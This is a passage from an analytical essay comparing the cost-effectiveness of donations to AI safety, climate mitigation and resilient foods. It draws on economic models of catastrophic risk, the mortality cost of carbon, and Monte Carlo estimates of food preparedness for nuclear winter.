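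Jones concludes in his slides that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify, but he does not insist on the larger numbers. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying that he can't give the exact right number.

### A cost-benefit case for governments

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the same reasoning to public budgets. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They conclude from published estimates of the three risks that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

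Their calculation for the United States has four steps:

1. A set of programmes costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
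4. Discounting at 7% a year for a decade leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The benefits exceed the costs, and most of the inputs are conservative. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Using that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. They also tried a stricter standard from health policy, which values a year of healthy life at $100,000. By that standard, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, only slightly more than the programmes cost.

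The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one, and claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. If the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, the programmes fail the basic test.

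Both of them care about the long-term future, but they don't want governments to base policy on it. Many citizens reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that accepted this premise would also have to go much further than most voters would tolerate. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed colonies to restart civilisation, all for tiny reductions in risk. A democratic government could not keep such a policy for long.

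Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay to protect themselves. Shulman and Thornley expect it to lower existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, since the best projects already pass a cost-benefit test. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges, from which a few survivors could rebuild after a disaster. These do little for most people alive today, so governments should fund them only as far as citizens will pay out of concern for the future. Even $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

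### What society would pay to avoid AI doom

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much a society would give up to eliminate the danger from AI. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They imagine a planner who chooses for all of humanity between two futures in which AI makes the economy grow equally fast, and much faster than it would otherwise. The AI is safe in the first future but may kill everyone in the second. They calculate the share of consumption that the planner would give up every year, forever, to be sure of the safe future.

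The price depends heavily on the discount rate and on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner tried discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year and risk aversion values from 0.7 to 2.

With risk aversion of 1, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In the paper's formula, losing a tenth of all future welfare is as bad as living on an eighth of normal consumption every year. Under the same assumptions, the planner would still give up 25% of consumption to remove a much smaller danger, a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes over and a further 1% chance 50 years later. For this smaller danger, the figure is at least 12% under every combination of discounting and growth in the paper's table.

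Higher risk aversion makes the planner more cautious still. When the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so enormous wealth adds little to it, while extinction still eliminates all of it. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. At that value, with the same discount rate and growth, the planner would develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%, compared with 45% at a value of 1. Economists still disagree about this parameter, and a modest change in it changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160.

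Jones found a similar pattern in earlier work, which his slides summarise. People with risk aversion of 1 would accept a one-time 33% chance of extinction in exchange for growth of 10% a year, and more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even very cautious people would accept about 25%. To someone who counts only people alive today, a death from cancer is as bad as a death from AI. The present-lives argument therefore supports funding safety research more strongly than delaying AI, because a delay could also lead to deaths by postponing cures.

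Growiec and Prettner count future people as well as those alive today. Their planner adds up welfare forever, giving people less weight the later they live. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, nearly 40% of the value of the safe future comes more than 50 years after the AI takes over, when many of today's adults would be dead anyway.

They also leave out what it would cost to lower the risk, or whether money can do it. They call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal" because actual spending is close to zero as a share of world GDP. But as Parson objected to Posner, a high willingness to pay justifies no spending unless some available measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe.

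### From a national budget to a donation

Some readers have concluded directly from these totals that AI safety is underfunded. The pseudonymous forum user Impatient_Longtermist (2025) titled a summary of Jones's paper *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, meaning that AI safety receives less than a thousandth of the funding it should. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Even if that is right, a donor's next dollar might do more good elsewhere.

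Converted into costs per life, the results look different to a donor than to a government, because a US agency will pay up to about $10 million to save a life, while bednets save one for about $4,000. Shulman and Thornley's programmes would save at least 5 million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or at most $80,000 a life. With the larger risk reduction they think more realistic, the cost is $16,000 a life. In Jones's main case, the first $1 billion of American spending would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.12 in a million, which saves roughly 1,000 lives worldwide at $1 million each. A government that valued foreign lives as highly as its own citizens' would be willing to pay any of these amounts, but a donor would save more lives with bednets.

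These figures are for very large programmes, and a donor can look for the best projects within them. To save as many people alive today, in expectation, as the same money spent on bednets, a $1 million grant has to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 33 million, three times the reduction Greaves and MacAskill assumed. A donor who thinks a well-chosen grant does better needs a reason from outside these economic models.

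Leaving out future generations also narrows AI's lead over the other catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley rely on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. If only permanent losses matter, AI is 100 times as important. But Ord also gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance, and Shulman and Thornley assume that it would kill at least 5 billion people. That is at least 250 million expected deaths, compared with 820 million from AI if an AI catastrophe kills everyone. AI is then at most about three times as important, and a donor who could reduce the nuclear risk four times as cheaply would prevent more expected deaths per dollar by doing so.

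The case for pandemic spending is easier to check than the case for AI safety spending, because there has been no AI disaster to compare estimates against. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic programmes to cost less than that and achieve more, even if they never prevent anything worse than Covid-19. They also think that replacing fossil fuels would pass the cost-benefit test if countries shared the expense. Jones notes that his model would also work for climate change or asteroids.

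To rank AI safety first by its benefit to people alive today, a donor would need an estimate of what an additional dollar achieves in AI safety, where funding has grown quickly, and comparable estimates for the alternatives. None of these works provides those estimates. Jones studies only AI, as do Growiec and Prettner, and Shulman and Thornley give one figure for all their programmes combined.

A donor might also do more good by persuading a government to spend than by funding projects directly. If, as a hypothetical example, $10 million of advocacy raised the chance that the United States adopts Shulman and Thornley's programmes by one percentage point, it would save 50,000 expected lives at a cost to the donor of $200 each, though taxpayers would also pay an expected $4 billion. But of the $320 billion in costs that they itemise, nearly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion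 is for AI. To make the same case for AI, advocates would need a list of measures a government could adopt and an estimate of how much each would lower the risk.

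## The case for giving to climate mitigation

Climate advocates have had a list of policies to push for for decades, including carbon prices, subsidies for clean power, limits on methane leaks and public money for energy research. Economists have estimated what many of these measures cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. In 2018, Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock collected estimates of roughly $3 a tonne for reforestation, $25 for wind subsidies and $500 for solar panel subsidies.

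The evidence of harm is stronger for climate change than for AI. The world has already warmed by more than 1 °C, and physicists have understood since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide traps heat. Anyone can also check whether a country's emissions are falling, while AI safety donors have no comparable way to check their progress.

The other part of the argument is that a donation can influence how much larger sums are spent. Johannes Ackva, who manages the Climate Fund at Founders Pledge, estimates that philanthropy makes up only about 1/200 of climate spending. In Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025), he advises donors to support organisations that influence how society spends the rest. A charity that improves a government's energy budget even slightly may reduce emissions more than it could by planting trees.

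### What a tonne is worth

The value of a climate gift has two factors:

value per dollar = tonnes avoided per dollar × damage per tonne

The social cost of carbon measures the damage from emissions in money, and the mortality cost of carbon measures it in deaths. A donor should use only one of them, because most estimates of the social cost already include some deaths, and adding the two would count those deaths twice.

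The best-known mortality estimate comes from *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021), which added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. For each year from 2020 to 2100, the calculation multiplies three numbers: the warming caused by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, the percentage rise in the death rate per degree, and the deaths expected that year anyway. Adding up the years gives one death per 4,434 tonnes. The hypothetical Project B used a rounded version of this figure.

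The result depends heavily on how hot the world gets, because deaths rise faster than temperature. Bressler projects about 100,000 extra deaths a year below 2 °C of warming and more than 4 million at 4 °C. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 therefore cause 5 deaths in the late 2040s and 40 in the last five years of the century, out of 226 in total. A donor who counts only people alive now, or in the next few decades, would leave out many of these deaths.

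The most common objection to Bressler's headline number is that his baseline reaches 4.1 °C by 2100. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows national policies, has projected 2.5 to 2.9 °C under policies already in place. Bressler's estimate for a path that reaches 2.4 °C is probably the better guide, and it falls to one death per 9,318 tonnes.

The estimates vary widely even for a given emissions path. In the baseline, the high estimate is one death per 1,475 tonnes. The low estimate is negative, which means extra emissions save lives on balance because warmer winters prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause. Bressler surveyed 100 studies and found only three broad enough to base his estimate on. He left out deaths from infectious disease, war, hunger and floods, as well as the lives that cleaner air would save, so he thinks the true number of deaths per tonne is probably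 higher.

Cost per death also leaves out how many years of life are lost. Heat mostly kills old people, while malaria mostly kills young children, so preventing a death by cutting emissions usually saves fewer years of life than preventing one with a bednet. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group whose data Bressler used, counted lost years instead of deaths, valued them by regional income, and estimated the mortality part of the social cost of carbon at $38 a tonne. When it valued every life equally, as Bressler does, its estimate was $149.

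Estimates of the full social cost range even more widely. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 a tonne, or at $120 or $340 if future damage is discounted more or less heavily. Bressler raised the DICE estimate from $37 to $258 by adding mortality, with a range from −$69 to $545. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated $1,056 in a 2024 working paper and more than $1,200 in a later version. Earlier economists had compared hot and cold years within countries. Bilal and Känzig used changes in global average temperature, which track extreme weather more closely, and found much larger economic losses. The drawback of their method is that there is only one global average a year, and many other things affect the world economy at the same time.

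The table combines these figures with four possible costs of avoiding a tonne.

| Cost per tonne avoided | Cost per life, 4.1 °C path | Cost per life, 2.4 °C path | Damage avoided per dollar at $190 a tonne | Damage avoided per dollar at $1,200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $443 | $932 | $1,900 | $12,000 |
| $1 | $4,434 | $9,318 | $190 | $1,200 |
| $10 | $44,340 | $93,180 | $19 | $120 |
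| $100 | $443,400 | $931,800 | $1.90 | $12 |

At $1 a tonne, a climate gift costs about as much per life saved as bednets on the hotter path and more than twice as much on the cooler one. At $10 a tonne, bednets save lives for far less. The money columns are a poor basis for comparison with bednets, though they make climate gifts look better, because the models behind the social cost of carbon use values far below $9 million for lives in poor countries. At $9 million a life, a charity that saves a life for $4,000 returns $2,250 per dollar.

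An AI safety grant would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 77 million to match a $1 million climate gift that cuts emissions for $1 a tonne on the cooler path.

The climate gifts that are easiest to check, such as paying for wind power, mostly cost $10 or more per tonne avoided, and at that price bednets save more lives per dollar. Climate giving beats bednets only if advocacy is much cheaper per tonne, and nobody can measure how many tonnes advocacy avoids.

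### Why advocacy might cost a dollar a tonne or less

Founders Pledge describes advocacy as a chain. A grant fills a charity's funding gap, the charity's work helps change a policy, the policy changes conditions in one country, and those conditions affect emissions elsewhere, for example by making a technology cheaper.

An invented example shows how this could produce a very low cost per tonne. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on clean technology and avoid 200 million tonnes, at $50 a tonne. A $1 million grant that raises the chance of this spending by one percentage point avoids an expected 2 million tonnes, at $0.50 each. If cheaper technology doubles the effect by spreading abroad, the cost falls to $0.25. With the same doubling, but a grant that raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the cost is $2.50.

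The donor's cost per tonne leaves out an expected $100 million of taxpayers' money. Including it raises the cost in the first version to about $50 a tonne. That is still well below a social cost of carbon of $190 a tonne, but the policy then costs far more per life saved than bednets do. The donor's lower figure is right only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on something much less useful.

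Founders Pledge once estimated that the Clean Air Task Force, a US advocacy group, had prevented emissions for about $0.11 a tonne by supporting 45Q, a tax credit for capturing and storing carbon. Founders Pledge put the chance that the credit had no effect at 50%. It also assumed that carbon capture would become about 10% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, and that other countries would then adopt it.

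Critics objected that the credit might keep open coal plants that wind farms would otherwise have replaced. Supporters answered that carbon capture at coal plants was unlikely to succeed anyway and that the technology would matter most for cement and chemicals. The critics' objection is an example of sign uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a project lowers or raises a risk. Allowing for a 50% chance of no effect doesn't account for the possibility that the credit raised emissions.

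Founders Pledge says that this calculation did not determine its grants. In its later method, outlined in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, it tries to establish which options are better than others, for example because other funders neglect them, without claiming to know the exact cost per tonne. Ackva has still defended an expected cost of roughly $0.10 to $10 a tonne, which implies a cost per life saved anywhere from well below to far above that of bednets.

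Giving Green, another adviser to climate donors, started in 2019 by evaluating carbon offsets and later moved to what it calls systems change, meaning policy, technology and markets. Its *Eager to Measure the Impact of Your Climate Donation* gives an expected cost of about $1 a tonne for its recommended charities. Giving Green considers a charity for its top list if the estimate is below $10 a tonne. It also warns that nobody can measure the true cost precisely, and one of its own comparisons implies a much higher figure. It suggests that a $50 gift might do as much as taking a car off the road for a year. An average car in the United States emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, so that comparison implies about $11 a tonne.

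### What the policy reversals did to these estimates

Most of these estimates assume that policies last, but many in the United States have not. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes cuts to clean energy tax credits, new obstacles to renewable projects, and staff losses at the Department of Energy, which also cancelled projects that Congress had already funded. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its climate rules.

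Suppose the policy in the invented example was meant to avoid the same number of tonnes each year for 20 years, but a new government repeals it after four. The donor's cost then rises from $0.50 to $2.50 a tonne. The loss is smaller if the policy has already made a technology cheaper, because a repeal does not undo that. This is one reason Founders Pledge favours innovation. Congress cut support for renewables in 2025 but kept tax credits for newer technologies.

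Ackva and colleagues blame part of the backlash on climate donors, who gave left-leaning groups at least ten times as much as right-of-centre ones. They also say that large environmental groups opposed faster permitting because it might help some fossil fuel projects, and that this opposition blocked many more clean projects. If this is right, some past donations to climate advocacy increased emissions.

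The Climate Fund has responded by paying for conservative climate groups and spreading its grants across regions. It granted about $39 million in 2025, including $22.8 million through DEPLOY/US, which supports right-of-centre groups. A separate $1 million grant helped eight such groups defend the Loan Programs Office, which lends to new energy projects. Congress kept the office and created a related programme with $1 billion of funding authority. If the grant raised the chance of that outcome by even one percentage point, it added an expected $10 million of funding authority. But the energy secretary also supported the office, so the groups may have made no difference.

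Another claimed success is harder to accept. Founders Pledge reports that its support for a European advocacy hub, which began in April 2025, has started to produce results, and cites the EU's Clean Industrial Deal as an example. But the European Commission had already published that plan in February.

The outlook changed again in 2026, when war between the United States and Iran disrupted energy supplies. Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) reports that coal became more important to energy security in much of Asia, while sales of renewables and electric vehicles surged. In Europe, higher living costs put more pressure on climate policy. Founders Pledge used a new model to decide how much of its money to move to Europe. It acknowledges that climate donors have never had the kind of randomised trials that support global health charities, so its model depends on judgement about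 politics. A cost of $1 a tonne remains possible for a well-chosen grant, but older estimates that assumed stable policy are probably too low.

### The argument from the worst cases

Average damage may not be the best reason to cut emissions. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that very unlikely but extreme warming could dominate the whole calculation. His "dismal theorem" works as follows:

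1. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Weitzman read the studies of the time as leaving about a 1% chance of more than 10 °C.
2. Limited data also leave the spread of possible values uncertain. Allowing for this gives the distribution a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the temperature rises.
3. Consumption, by contrast, shrinks exponentially as the temperature rises.
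4. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. In the usual formula its value is C⁻ᵑ, where C is consumption and η is risk aversion, and this grows without limit as C approaches zero.
5. Multiplying the value of that unit by the probability of each outcome, and adding the results, gives an infinite total.

A made-up example shows why the expected value of an extra dollar grows without limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, and that each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely. With risk aversion of 2, each tenfold fall makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. The first case then adds 1% × 100, or 1, to the dollar's expected value, the second adds 0.1% × 10,000, or 10, and the third adds 100.

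The theorem, read literally, implies that people today should give up almost everything to make a little more future consumption certain, which Weitzman did not recommend. He showed that the answer becomes finite if consumption cannot fall below some minimum, but then depends mostly on the minimum chosen. He concluded that economists should trust ordinary cost-benefit results for climate change much less than they did.

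Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under the special conditions that the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. People who take small risks of death every day do not behave as if the second condition were true. The evidence on the tail has also changed. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming.

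Even if Weitzman's theorem is right, it cannot be used to rank climate above AI. He listed pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems among the dangers that might have similar worst cases, and a donor cannot use expected value to choose between two causes if the expected losses from both are infinite. The theorem also concerns the value of future consumption, and is little help in estimating how much avoiding a tonne of emissions reduces the chance of catastrophe.

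Luke Kemp and colleagues made a less mathematical version of the argument in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They argued that scientists had studied the worst climate outcomes far too little, and that warming above 3 °C received less attention than its probability justified. They proposed research on how warming could kill large numbers of people through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. In one scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with about 30 million when they wrote.

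*Climate Endgame* gave no probability for a global collapse, arguing that nobody had done the research needed to estimate one. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that researchers already rely heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios. Both complaints could be true, since many studies of extreme emissions look at average economic losses and few follow what would happen to states and food systems. *Climate Endgame* gives a strong reason to fund that research, but less guidance on how much avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth.

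### War, famine and other indirect risks

Many people who rank climate highly worry more about the political effects of heat than about heat itself. Failed harvests and migration could bring down governments, and nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan could fight over water. A country in crisis might also neglect its safeguards against pandemics or dangerous AI.

These effects belong in the calculation, but a donor has to multiply their probability by their size, as with any other effect. Suppose, generously, that all the emissions expected by 2100 raise Ord's 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war by a tenth, to 5.5%. If such a war kills 5 billion people, that adds 25 million expected deaths. Total emissions would be about 3.8 trillion tonnes, so this is one death per 150,000 tonnes, which would add only about 3% to Bressler's central estimate.

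A donor worried about war could also fund work to prevent it directly. Under the same assumptions, $1 million spent on cutting emissions at $1 a tonne would lower the chance of nuclear war by about 1 in 750 million. A $1 million grant for diplomacy or arms control would need to lower it by only slightly more to be the better choice. John Halstead, who has studied climate risk for longtermist donors, makes the same argument about relations between the great powers.

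The reply is weaker against a risk that nobody can name in advance. Warming could make many crises slightly worse at once, and a donor cannot fund a separate project against each of them, but avoided emissions reduce all of these effects together. But this justifies putting climate first only if the effects add up to many times the deaths from heat, and the calculation for nuclear war does not support that.

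### What the Climate Fund does for the long-term future

A published estimate applies the longtermist method to Founders Pledge's Climate Fund. It puts the existential risk from climate change at 0.01%, the geometric mean of guesses by Ord (0.1%), 80,000 Hours (0.01%) and Halstead (0.001%). Dividing this by the emissions expected by 2100 gives the risk per tonne. The other input is the number of tonnes the fund avoids per dollar. Ackva had supplied a range for the fund's costs, from a hundredth of a cent to $10 a tonne.

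In 10 million simulations, giving $1 billion to the fund lowered existential risk by 0.64 basis points on average. This is a cost of $16 million per microprobability, about three times the median funding threshold of $4.6 million.

Even that result is too favourable. The simulated fund avoided 2,340 tonnes per dollar on average, but in half of the simulations it avoided fewer than 32, so a few extraordinary successes produced most of the average. One microprobability costs $3.7 billion at $0.10 a tonne, the low end of the range Ackva later defended, and $37 billion at $1 a tonne.

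Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 spent on climate mitigation at $1 a tonne would save about 0.27 lives by reducing existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the same $100 are 0.025 lives for bednets and 100 for AI safety. A longtermist who trusts the one-basis-point guess should therefore rank climate far below AI safety but above bednets.

Founders Pledge largely agrees. Ackva replied that climate was not the best use of an additional dollar for reducing existential risk, and that he tends to steer donors away from it when they are choosing between climate and longtermist causes. Matt Lerner, the research director, said that many of the organisation's roughly 1,700 members will give to climate regardless of what it recommends, and that it wants those gifts to do as much good as possible. He described the fund as "better than most things, but not as good as the best things". Lerner's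 reasoning gives donors already committed to climate a good reason to use the fund, but it doesn't apply to donors who are free to choose any cause.

### Critics of the longtermist ranking

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, rejects the ranking itself. In a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Torres argued that longtermism makes almost any disaster look minor so long as some people survive to rebuild. On this view, a theory is mistaken if it counts the deaths of hundreds of millions of people as a small setback, particularly when most of them are poor and did little to cause the warming. Torres also fears that such a theory could give rich countries an excuse not to act.

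Longtermists reply that those deaths still matter despite the lower rank, because the ranking concerns only where one more person or dollar would do the most good. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill also gives a longtermist reason to stop burning coal, since the survivors of a collapse might need it to rebuild industry.

The reply answers the charge of indifference, but Torres is right that the ranking depends on giving enormous weight to people who may never exist. Leaving those people out of the calculation helps the case for climate less than one might expect, because climate donations must then compete with bednets, which save the same poor people now at a cost per life that researchers have measured in trials. Someone who believes that rich countries owe a debt for the damage they cause has a better reason to choose climate, since that duty would remain even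 if another donation saved more lives. However, this is a reason of justice, which expected value does not capture.

### How AI growth changes the value of cutting emissions

If AI makes clean energy cheap, as longtermists hope, cutting emissions today matters less. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, August 2026) tested a more modest version of this idea by adding an AI sector to DICE, a model of the economy and climate. In the expanded model, AI uses energy, speeds up economic growth, helps other industries emit less and helps people adapt to warming. The paper compared a future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with one in which it starts a new industrial revolution.

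| | No added AI growth | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, weak climate policy | 62 billion tonnes | 76 billion | 111 billion |
| Extra warming by 2100, weak climate policy | – | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2050, weak climate policy | $166 | $126 | $425 |
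| Best carbon tax in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |

AI raises emissions in both futures, because the extra growth and computing add more than AI saves. To offset the increase, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by a further 28% in the modest future and 90% in the transformative one.

The best amount of abatement depends on how AI develops. Without AI, the model's optimal policy still leaves 23% of emissions in 2100. With transformative AI, the optimal policy has stricter cuts from about 2060 and reaches net zero by the end of the century. With modest AI, slightly weaker cuts are best, because adaptation reduces the damage from each tonne. A tonne emitted in 2025 then does $61 of damage instead of $84, so a donor who expects this future should value a climate gift about a quarter less. Almost all of that reduction comes from assumed adaptation on a scale nobody has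 yet observed, and without it the damage would be $83 per tonne.

Ye and colleagues found that the discount rate and the assumed damage from warming affect the best carbon price more than AI's emissions do. Their model excludes the two possibilities that matter most to longtermists, an AI catastrophe and an AI system capable enough to make clean energy almost free. Within these limits, their results contradict the idea that AI growth makes climate policy unnecessary. If policy stays weak, the climate damage that AI adds offsets about a fifth of its economic gains in the modest scenario and a quarter in the transformative one. With the best carbon tax, it offsets about 4% and 1%, respectively.

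## The case for pandemic, nuclear and food supply risks

Donors who think AI is the greatest danger can still conclude that their next dollar should go elsewhere. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, while some work on other catastrophes is so poorly funded that the cheapest useful steps may still lack a funder. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates that all direct spending on resilient foods totalled less than $1 million, most of it volunteers' time. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie noted that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million.

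Denkenberger and colleagues accept that AI is the more important risk but argue that the first $100 million or so spent on resilient foods would do more good than further money for AI safety.

### Feeding people without sunlight

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would burn many cities, and the smoke could block sunlight for 5 to 10 years. The world stores roughly half a year's food. By one estimate, about 90% of the war's survivors would starve if the sun were blocked for five years, assuming that trade continued but nobody migrated or sent aid. A very large volcanic eruption or asteroid impact could have similar effects. Smaller shocks, such as a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents at once, might cut world food production by about 10%, which could make food unaffordable for the poorest people.

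Preventing nuclear war would be best, but that work already receives billions of dollars a year. Storing years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished. But most of the world's industry would still be running after the war, so companies could turn plant fibre into sugar or feed natural gas to bacteria that make protein. Farmers could grow mushrooms and seaweed, and raise crops in simple tropical greenhouses. Donors would pay for research, planning and trial runs before the disaster, not for the food itself.

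### The food model

Denkenberger and colleagues used a Monte Carlo model, the kind of random simulation that Jones ran for AI spending, with 32,000 runs. For each kind of catastrophe, the calculation is roughly:

benefit per dollar = yearly probability × years the preparation stays useful × share of humanity's potential lost × share of that loss avoided ÷ cost

"Potential" means everything the long-term future could be worth. The model measures it as a percentage, which avoids guessing how many people will ever live.

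There are two versions. David Denkenberger chose some of the inputs for the survey version and took the others from a survey of researchers who study catastrophic risks. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the inputs for the expert version. The table gives averages, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
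| Cost of research and planning | $80 million (26–190) | $40 million (10–100) |
| Years it stays useful | 20 (5–50) | 75 (30–150) |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% (0.006–2) | 0.5% (0.02–1.5) |
| Potential lost in such a war | 42% (1–90) | 7% (5–10) |
| Share of that loss avoided | 30% (3–90) | 20% (10–50) |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% (1–8) | 0.9% (0.5–1.5) |
| Potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% (0.03–40) | 0.03% (0.001–0.1) |
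| Share of that loss avoided | 30% (2–70) | 30% (10–70) |

The chance of nuclear war in the survey version starts from a 2013 study of how a false alarm could lead one side to launch its missiles. Denkenberger and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to that study's range, with parameters a = 0.61 and b = 30.19. Its average, a ÷ (a + b), is 2% a year. Each year without a war adds one to b, so the 47 years without one from 1975 to 2022 lower the average to about 0.8%. The table's figure is lower, at 0.6%, because the model assumes that the coming years also pass without a war. The model leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China, so the true figure could well be higher.

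Multiplying the averages in the survey version implies that preparing for nuclear war saves about 1.5% of humanity's potential and preparing for 10% food shortfalls saves another 2.3%, at a total cost of $80 million. In the expert version, the figures are 0.5% and 0.006%. More than half of the benefit in the survey version therefore comes from preparing for smaller food shocks, which Sandberg thought would hardly affect the long-term future.

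Preparation could also do harm by making nuclear war seem less terrible. When scientists warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s, the expected death toll from a war rose about tenfold, and arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War lasted. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that this reduction in arsenals lowered the damage a war could do by around 10%. They inferred that a backup food plan would lose about 1% of its benefit through larger arsenals. Their model used average losses of 4% in its survey version and 0.4% in its expert version.

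### The AI model

For AI, both versions use the same model, adapted from work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It has four steps:

1. AI is expected to cost humanity about 5% of its potential. This combines a direct estimate of 8% with an indirect one of about 4%, which multiplies a 16% total existential risk this century by AI's share of roughly a quarter. The indirect estimate gets twice the weight.
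2. About 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and doubling their work would avert a further 3% of the AI catastrophes.
3. One extra researcher therefore averts 3% ÷ 500 of them. The model multiplies this by 1.4 because earlier additions help more than later ones, and by 2.3 because a recruit tends to bring in others.
4. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

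With these averages, $6 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 100,000, which is roughly $60 million per basis point. Paying for 500 careers would cost $3 billion, the amount Denkenberger and colleagues expected the field to receive anyway.

### Results and how to reverse them

The table gives the share of simulations in which resilient foods did more good per dollar than AI safety.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Expert version |
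|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 98% | 99% |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 92% | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

The confidence falls because the model assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each proportional increase in spending does equal good, so later dollars do less.

In the survey version, resilient foods were on average 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety for the next dollar and 6 times as cost-effective for the 100 millionth dollar. In the expert version, the ratios were 100 and about 4. These ratios are less reliable than the percentages. For the average dollar in the survey version, the ratio is 20, but multiplying the average inputs gives more than 200, probably because a few extreme simulations raise the average for AI.

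The AI model implies a cost of $16 to $12,000 per life saved among people alive today. In an earlier study, Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated that preparing for 10% food shortfalls would cost $0.20 to $400 per life saved. If those figures are right, a donor who gives no weight to future generations could also prefer resilient foods.

To test the result, Denkenberger and colleagues moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead of the next dollar spent on food. In the survey version, this took three changes at once: a 0.0048% yearly chance of nuclear war, a loss of only 0.005% of humanity's potential in a 10% food shortfall, and preparation that avoids only 3% of the loss from nuclear war. In the expert version, it took five changes, including a cost of $100 million and a useful life of 30 years.

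The result for the 100 millionth dollar is easier to overturn. In the expert version, food's roughly fourfold advantage over AI safety disappears if nuclear war destroys about 2% of humanity's potential instead of 7%. The test also did not vary the AI inputs. If AI threatens 10% of humanity's potential, as Toby Ord estimates, and doubling the work on AI safety averts 10% of that loss, AI safety does about six times as well as in the test, enough to match the 100 millionth dollar for food in the survey version.

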